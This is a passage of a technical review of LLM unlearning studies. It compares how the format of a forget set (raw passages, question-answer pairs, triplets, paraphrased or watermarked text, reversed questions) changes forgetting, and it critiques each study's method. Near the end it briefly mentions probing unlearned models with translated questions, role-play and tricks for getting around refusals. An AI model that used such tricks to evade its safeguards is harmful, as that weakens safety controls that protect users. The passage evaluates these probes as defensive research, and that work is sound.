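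Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference corrects for much of this overlap, because the reference learned the shared facts too. MUSE includes that comparison, but Jiang and colleagues report no retrained model for their new questions. Removing exact matches is a rougher correction, because it misses facts that are worded differently in the retain set and facts that the model knew before fine-tuning. For example, one of Jiang and colleagues' questions asks when the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. The unlearned model still answered 1472, but Llama 2 might have given that answer without ever seeing the BBC article.

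### Plain text and the chat template

Chat models receive each question inside a template, which uses fixed markers to separate the user's words from the model's reply. Articles and novels contain no such markers, so a forget set of documents also differs from a chat test in this way. The template might help the model retrieve a fact it no longer produces in running text, but the evidence is inconclusive. Ye and colleagues and Fan and colleagues unlearned plain text from chat models, but neither team compared the same questions with and without the template. In the Kuwait City experiment, both versions of the prompt used the same template, so the template can't explain why the name came back.

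### An experiment that would isolate format

The experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of format from the effect of loss. They presented each fact to be forgotten either as a sentence or as a question with the options Yes, No and Unknown. They kept the facts, the losses and the maximum number of passes the same. They ran each method on all the model's parameters and also with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

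The table shows some of the LoRA results. The first number in each cell is the forgetting score, where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete forgetting. The second is the share of 2,000 neighbouring facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Method | Llama 3, sentences | Llama 3, questions | Qwen2.5, sentences | Qwen2.5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.107 / 0.960 | 0.145 / 0.996 | 0.122 / 0.827 | 0.474 / 0.929 |
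| GA, retain training | 0.154 / 0.997 | 0.433 / 0.993 | 0.195 / 0.967 | 0.098 / 0.943 |
| NPO | 0.181 / 0.989 | 0.690 / 0.936 | 0.389 / 0.943 | 0.055 / 0.929 |

With NPO, questions worked far better than sentences on Llama 3 and far worse on Qwen2.5. The question format produced more forgetting in 14 of the paper's 20 comparisons, but in seven of those the model changed its answers on more than a fifth of the neighbouring facts. With GA on all of Llama 3's parameters, for example, switching from sentences to questions raised forgetting from 0.157 to 0.796 but cut agreement on neighbouring facts from 0.951 to 0.262. Wei and colleagues suggest that the question format targets the output "Yes". Every test also used Yes, No and Unknown as the possible answers, so a model that had only learned to avoid "Yes" would appear to have forgotten the targets and would also fail on their neighbours.

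The experiment has no passage continuation test, so it covers only half of the comparison. The final amount of training also varied, because the researchers kept the last checkpoint with at least about 80% agreement on neighbouring facts, or the best one available if none reached that level.

*DUET* (2026) tests the opposite mismatch. Its method trains a model to imitate a teacher model that is given an extra instruction. The researchers turned Harry Potter questions into passages for the model to complete, and the version trained on statements did better on them than the one trained on question-answer pairs. They had also rewritten the teacher's instruction to prevent such completions, so format wasn't the only change.

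*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) unlearned facts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, using either text alone or text with images, and tested each resulting model in both forms. Unlearning with images carried over to text-only questions better than text-only unlearning carried over to questions with images. Testing only in the form used for training could therefore overestimate forgetting.

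The equivalent experiment for documents would start with invented facts that a model can both recite from a passage and give in answer to a question. It would compare forget sets that present those facts as the original passages, as single sentences or as question-answer pairs, while keeping the loss and the retain set fixed. A proxy corpus would need a separate comparison because it may not state the facts at all.

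Equal training on passages and question-answer pairs is hard to define, because a passage has more tokens than a pair. If the model makes the same number of passes over each set, it trains on more tokens from the passages, but if the token counts are matched, it sees each pair more often than each passage. Experimenters could avoid the choice by saving the model throughout each run and comparing versions that have lost the same amount of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

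Every unlearned model would then take every test, from passage continuation to multiple choice, on both target and retained facts. The tests start from different scores and reward guessing differently, so the results need a common scale based on the retrained reference:

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{reference}}}$$

$S$ is the score on a given test. $F$ is 0 if nothing changed, 1 if the unlearned model matches the reference, and above 1 if unlearning overshot. For NPO with retain training on MUSE's news articles, $F$ is 1.52 on passages and 0.30 on questions.

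The results would form a grid of forgetting scores, with a row for each training format and a column for each test. If question-answer pairs make a stronger forget set, their whole row would be high. If multiple choice is slow to register forgetting, its whole column would be low. A format mismatch would produce high scores only where the training and test formats match. Repeating the grid with RMU, whose loss ignores which word is correct, would show whether the pattern holds under another loss.

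## Does rewriting or mixing the forget set help?

Several experiments cover small parts of that grid. Researchers have pruned an existing forget set, reduced it to bare facts, reworded it or added new kinds of questions, then unlearned each version with the same method.

### Novels and news as pruned text and triplets

Xiong, Pepe and Chang, in *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, ran one of these comparisons on MUSE's models and texts. Their worry about raw text is that an article may also state that Paris is the capital of France, which nobody wants the model to forget. They prepared three versions of each forget set:

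- raw text, meaning the unchanged articles or novels
- pruned text, from which a program had cut the words that a language model finds easiest to predict, leaving about three quarters of the material
- triplets, which Llama 3 405B extracted from the text and which each name two entities and the relation between them.

The magazine profile would shrink to triplets such as "Marta Ellinghaus, grew up in, Esbjerg", with no joke and probably no ferry horn.

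They ran GA, NPO and SimNPO, always with retain matching at the same weight. The table shows GA with MUSE's original retain sets. Each number is the percentage by which scores fell during unlearning, so a good forget set gives high numbers on the forget tests and low numbers on the retain tests.

| Forget set | News, forget tests | News, retain tests | Books, forget tests | Books, retain tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
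| Raw text | 47.9 | 24.9 | 82.8 | 53.9 |
| Pruned text | 48.2 | 28.9 | 76.1 | 34.2 |
| Triplets | 43.6 | 16.5 | 55.0 | 18.6 |

NPO and SimNPO came within six points of GA in every cell, so the form of the forget set mattered more here than the choice among these three losses.

Pruning looks useful on the novels, where it reduced forgetting by 7 points but preserved 20 more points of retained knowledge. On the news articles, it preserved no additional knowledge. Pruned news text led to more forgetting than raw text in only five of Xiong and colleagues' nine comparisons across methods and retain sets, although they write that it consistently leads to the most forgetting.

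The triplets did the least damage on both corpora, but they removed the least too. Stopping a run on raw text early would also reduce both, so without scores from partway through each run, we can't tell whether triplets are more selective or just train the model less. The triplets contain far fewer tokens than the other versions. Xiong and colleagues doubled the number of passes to make up for this, but that may not have equalised the amount of training. The better evidence that triplets are selective comes from the news articles, where forgetting was 4 points lower with triplets but retained knowledge was 8 points higher.

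The triplet result also depends heavily on the retain set. Xiong and colleagues split the retain texts by how many entities they share with the forget set, and unlearned with each part separately. With the raw novels as the forget set, the drop on the forget tests stayed between 82% and 83%. With triplets, the drop shrank from 55.0% to 32.6% for the high-overlap part and to 23.8% for the low-overlap part.

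Xiong and colleagues suggest that triplets work poorly on the novels because the model could recite them almost perfectly, and a triplet leaves out cues that the model relies on to find the memorized text. This is plausible, but the forgetting score in the table covers both continuing passages and answering questions, so it doesn't show which of these the model could still do. Because triplets contain none of Rowling's sentences, I expect the model to retain the passages better than the answers.

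All of this evidence comes from an undated report with no known peer-reviewed version. Its appendix still contains the template's placeholder text, and its results table doesn't include a measure of variation across repeated runs.

### Masked, reworded and watermarked text

Wang and colleagues found that the paraphrased and masked biology papers worked about as well as the originals. They also tried watermarked text. Some companies bias a model's word choices so that its output carries a hidden statistical signal, and a developer who generates forget text with such a model will run unlearning on text that contains this signal.

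A language model was asked to rewrite each text without changing its meaning or adding information, then to do so again with each of two watermarking schemes, KGW and SynthID. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions was 31.3% with the KGW rewrites and 32.2% with the SynthID rewrites, compared with 32.3% with the original papers. Its MMLU score was between 56.3% and 56.9% for every version.

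For the Harry Potter novels they used NPO on the MUSE model, with these results:

| Forget set | Passages | Questions | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original novels | 0.0 | 1.2 | −42.1 | 57.2 |
| 30% masked | 0.1 | 0.3 | −49.4 | 55.3 |
| Reworded | 0.1 | 0.0 | −53.4 | 50.7 |
| Watermarked, KGW | 0.1 | 1.0 | −53.5 | 56.9 |
| Watermarked, SynthID | 0.1 | 1.1 | −48.7 | 56.4 |

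After unlearning on a reworded version of the novels, the model could no longer recite them, so a forget set doesn't have to contain the exact sentences to suppress them. But the first two columns can't be used to rank the forget sets, because both scores fell to about zero with every version. All five runs also overshot MUSE's retrained reference.

The other two columns do show differences. Unlearning with the reworded novels lowered utility by 16 points, compared with 10 for the originals. It also barely changed the leakage score, so the real novels could still be identified as training text almost as easily as before. Wang and colleagues describe the leakage as strongly suppressed, which is hard to reconcile with a change from −57.5 to −53.4. A publisher who wants to remove the traces of a particular text has some reason to prefer the original as the forget set.

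### Why the changes made so little difference

Wang and colleagues think forgetting depends on a small number of important words, most of which survive rewording. They had an OpenAI model pick out the terms related to biology, chemistry and disease in the original papers and in each altered version. The overlap with the terms from the originals was 94.5% for reworded text, 92.3% for KGW and 89.4% for masked text. This fits their finding that unlearning on those terms alone works about as well as unlearning on the full papers.

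They also checked whether the unlearned models failed the same questions. Of the questions that at least one of two models got wrong, the share that both got wrong was above 93% for every altered version. For two unrelated models with about 32% accuracy, it would be about 52%. The high overlap is weaker evidence of identical forgetting than it looks, because it includes questions that Zephyr couldn't answer before unlearning, and two damaged models might both fall back on the same answer letter.

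These results are consistent with the experiments in which format mattered a great deal. A reworded biology paper is still a document, with the same technical terms spread through running text. Turning it into question-answer pairs is a much larger change, because the loss then applies to the answers.

The tests are also poor at detecting small differences. The biology scores all ended within nine points of guessing, and the Harry Potter scores ended at zero. Wu and colleagues measured forgetting at many unlearning strengths and found modest differences between exact training text and new wordings. A single score near the floor would probably not show these differences.

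The size of the target also matters. A paper on viruses mentions its subject in nearly every sentence, so random masking leaves plenty of relevant words. But the magazine profile names Esbjerg only once. If masking removes that word, or a paraphrase replaces it with "a Danish port", the forget set no longer contains the fact Ellinghaus wants removed.

### Harry Potter questions rewritten as statements

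*DUET* compares questions with statements under one unlearning method, which trains a student model to match a teacher model. The teacher is the original model with an added instruction to answer as if it had never known Harry Potter. The student gets the same question without the instruction and learns to match the teacher's scores for the most likely first tokens of the reply. The method needs only 100 questions without answers, which total about 1,300 tokens, compared with 1.44 million in the novels.

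The researchers then rewrote the question-answer items as statements and trained a second student on them. They tested both students by having them complete text built from Harry Potter questions. This test measures knowledge in another form, not recitation of the novels. The scores are ROUGE-L for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Model | Harry Potter questions | Harry Potter completions | General completions |
|---|---|---|---|
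| Before unlearning | 32.1 | 26.5 | 65.8 |
| DUET trained on questions | 4.3 | 7.1 | 55.3 |
| DUET trained on statements | – | 1.6 | 67.2 |

Most of the forgetting carried over from questions to completions. The score fell by 87% on questions and 73% on completions. Training on statements increased the drop on completions to 94%. It helped more with general text, which the statement-trained model completed slightly better than the original model did.

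*DUET* credits the match between training and test, but the teacher's instruction also changed. For statements, the instruction was to continue the text naturally while avoiding Harry Potter, which could explain why the student stayed good at continuing other text. In a separate experiment with questions, the Harry Potter score ranged from 4.3 to 28.4 when only the instruction changed, a much wider range than the gap between the two students on completions. There is also no question score for the statement-trained model, so the new format may have fixed the mismatch with completions but created one with questions.

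The same paper also compares the raw novels with question-answer pairs under GA and NPO. Each cell gives two scores, the first after unlearning on the novels and the second after unlearning on the pairs. The general questions require short open answers.

| Method | Harry Potter questions | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| GA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 75.8 | 24.9 / 36.5 |
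| GA, retain matching | 38.3 / 36.9 | 78.7 / 85.0 | 60.2 / 60.6 |
| NPO | 26.8 / 34.3 | 69.7 / 46.2 | 54.8 / 60.5 |
| NPO, retain matching | 33.6 / 25.6 | 80.3 / 26.4 | 59.5 / 60.6 |

Under GA, the pairs preserved far more than the novels did. Under NPO, the pairs harmed answers to general questions much more than the novels did, though the harm barely showed on MMLU, which is multiple choice. The amount of training also differed greatly. GA made three passes over each set, but the novels contain hundreds of times as much text, while NPO made one pass over the novels and five over the pairs. These results therefore don't show which format is better, only that the ranking can easily flip.

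### Asking about the same fact in both directions

Another option is to keep the original questions and add variants of them. Xu and colleagues raised forget quality on TOFU by adding a reworded copy of each question-answer pair. In their SUITE dataset, Peleg and colleagues added both reworded and reversed questions.

The experiment used 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster and Llama 3.2 3B. The narrower training set contained only direct questions, and SUITE added reverse ones, such as "Which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?" The test set also included indirect questions, which don't name the shuttle.

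A fact counts as remembered if the model reveals it in response to at least one version of a question. The first three columns give the percentage of facts remembered, and the last gives the average score on retained knowledge. The arrows go from the result with the narrower training set to the result with SUITE.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
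| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GA, retain training | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 → 12 | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 46.9 → 49.8 |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method.

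After NPO training on direct questions alone, reverse questions could still draw out 92% of the facts, compared with none after training on SUITE. Training on SUITE also extended forgetting slightly further to indirect questions, which neither training set contained. For NPO, the number of facts that only an indirect question could draw out fell from three to one.

Extra data doesn't explain the gains, because the sets were close in size, with 450 forget examples in SUITE and 400 in the narrower set. SUITE had 15 direct and 3 reverse examples per fact, while the narrower set had 16 direct ones.

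But the retain set also changed. The narrower version covered only related topics, mostly other space missions. SUITE added other facts about the same shuttle, general knowledge and unrelated uses of the word "Challenger", such as the Dodge car. It also added questions in the same form as the forget questions, including one about how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

SUITE also pairs each forget question with a retain question of the same form during training, and this pairing accounts for much of its effect. When Peleg and colleagues removed it, the share of facts that at least one question could draw out rose from 4% to 40% for GA with retain training, from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 36% to 72% for PDU.

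The settings also differed. GA with retain training used a learning rate ten times higher on the narrower set, which may partly explain why it kept so little there. Including reverse questions is the obvious explanation for the improvement on reverse questions, but none of the ablations removes only those questions, so the experiment can't show how much of the overall gain comes from them.

### Why RMU didn't benefit

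After unlearning with RMU on the direct questions, the model seems to have learned to react to the name "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues asked it ten harmless questions containing the word, such as which carmaker produces the Challenger, and it answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote the word with a lowercase c, it gave plausible answers, though many were wrong.

A reverse question supplies the 73 seconds and asks the model for the name, so it lacks the trigger. This may also reconcile the result with Wang and colleagues' experiments, since RMU could tolerate reworded forget text that keeps the important terms and still fail on a reworded question that omits them. It is less clear why adding reverse questions to the training data didn't help. Those questions contain details that could also have become triggers, yet 96% of the facts remained available.

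### The cost of more versions

Language models can now write most of the text, as GPT-4o-mini did for Zhu and colleagues, but people still have to check it. For each SUITE topic, Peleg and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to extract the facts, then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the training variants, and Gemini wrote separate ones for the test. Peleg and colleagues also checked by hand how close each group of retain questions was to the target. Training on one topic took about an hour and a half, so preparing the data may well be the larger part of the work.

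Unlearning can still work when the generator writes clumsily, though less well than with the original papers. At its strongest setting, KGW watermarking produced sentences like "Peptids is like very important for signal thing." RMU still lowered biology accuracy to 37.6% with this text, compared with 32.3% with the original papers. NPO lowered it to 32.7% and 26.0%, respectively.

Factual mistakes could do more harm. If the generator writes that Ellinghaus grew up in Aalborg instead of Esbjerg, unlearning that sentence may not remove the true fact. Kim and colleagues found that trying to unlearn facts the model never learned damages knowledge it should keep. Triplets seem especially vulnerable to factual mistakes, because a wrong entity leaves almost nothing useful in the example. When Jiang and colleagues automatically extracted facts from MUSE's texts, many were wrong, and Xiong and colleagues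 report no accuracy check on their triplets.

Mixing more forms into the forget set also doesn't guarantee that unlearning will extend to the forms left out. After unlearning four topics with SUITE, Peleg and colleagues tried questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other tricks for getting around refusals. For every method, these increased the share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points. That is encouraging, but the narrower training set also looked fairly successful until someone reversed the questions. Ellinghaus could put both "Where did Marta Ellinghaus grow up?" and "Which glaciologist grew up in Esbjerg?" in the forget set, and the model might still mention the town when someone asks it to write her a birthday speech.
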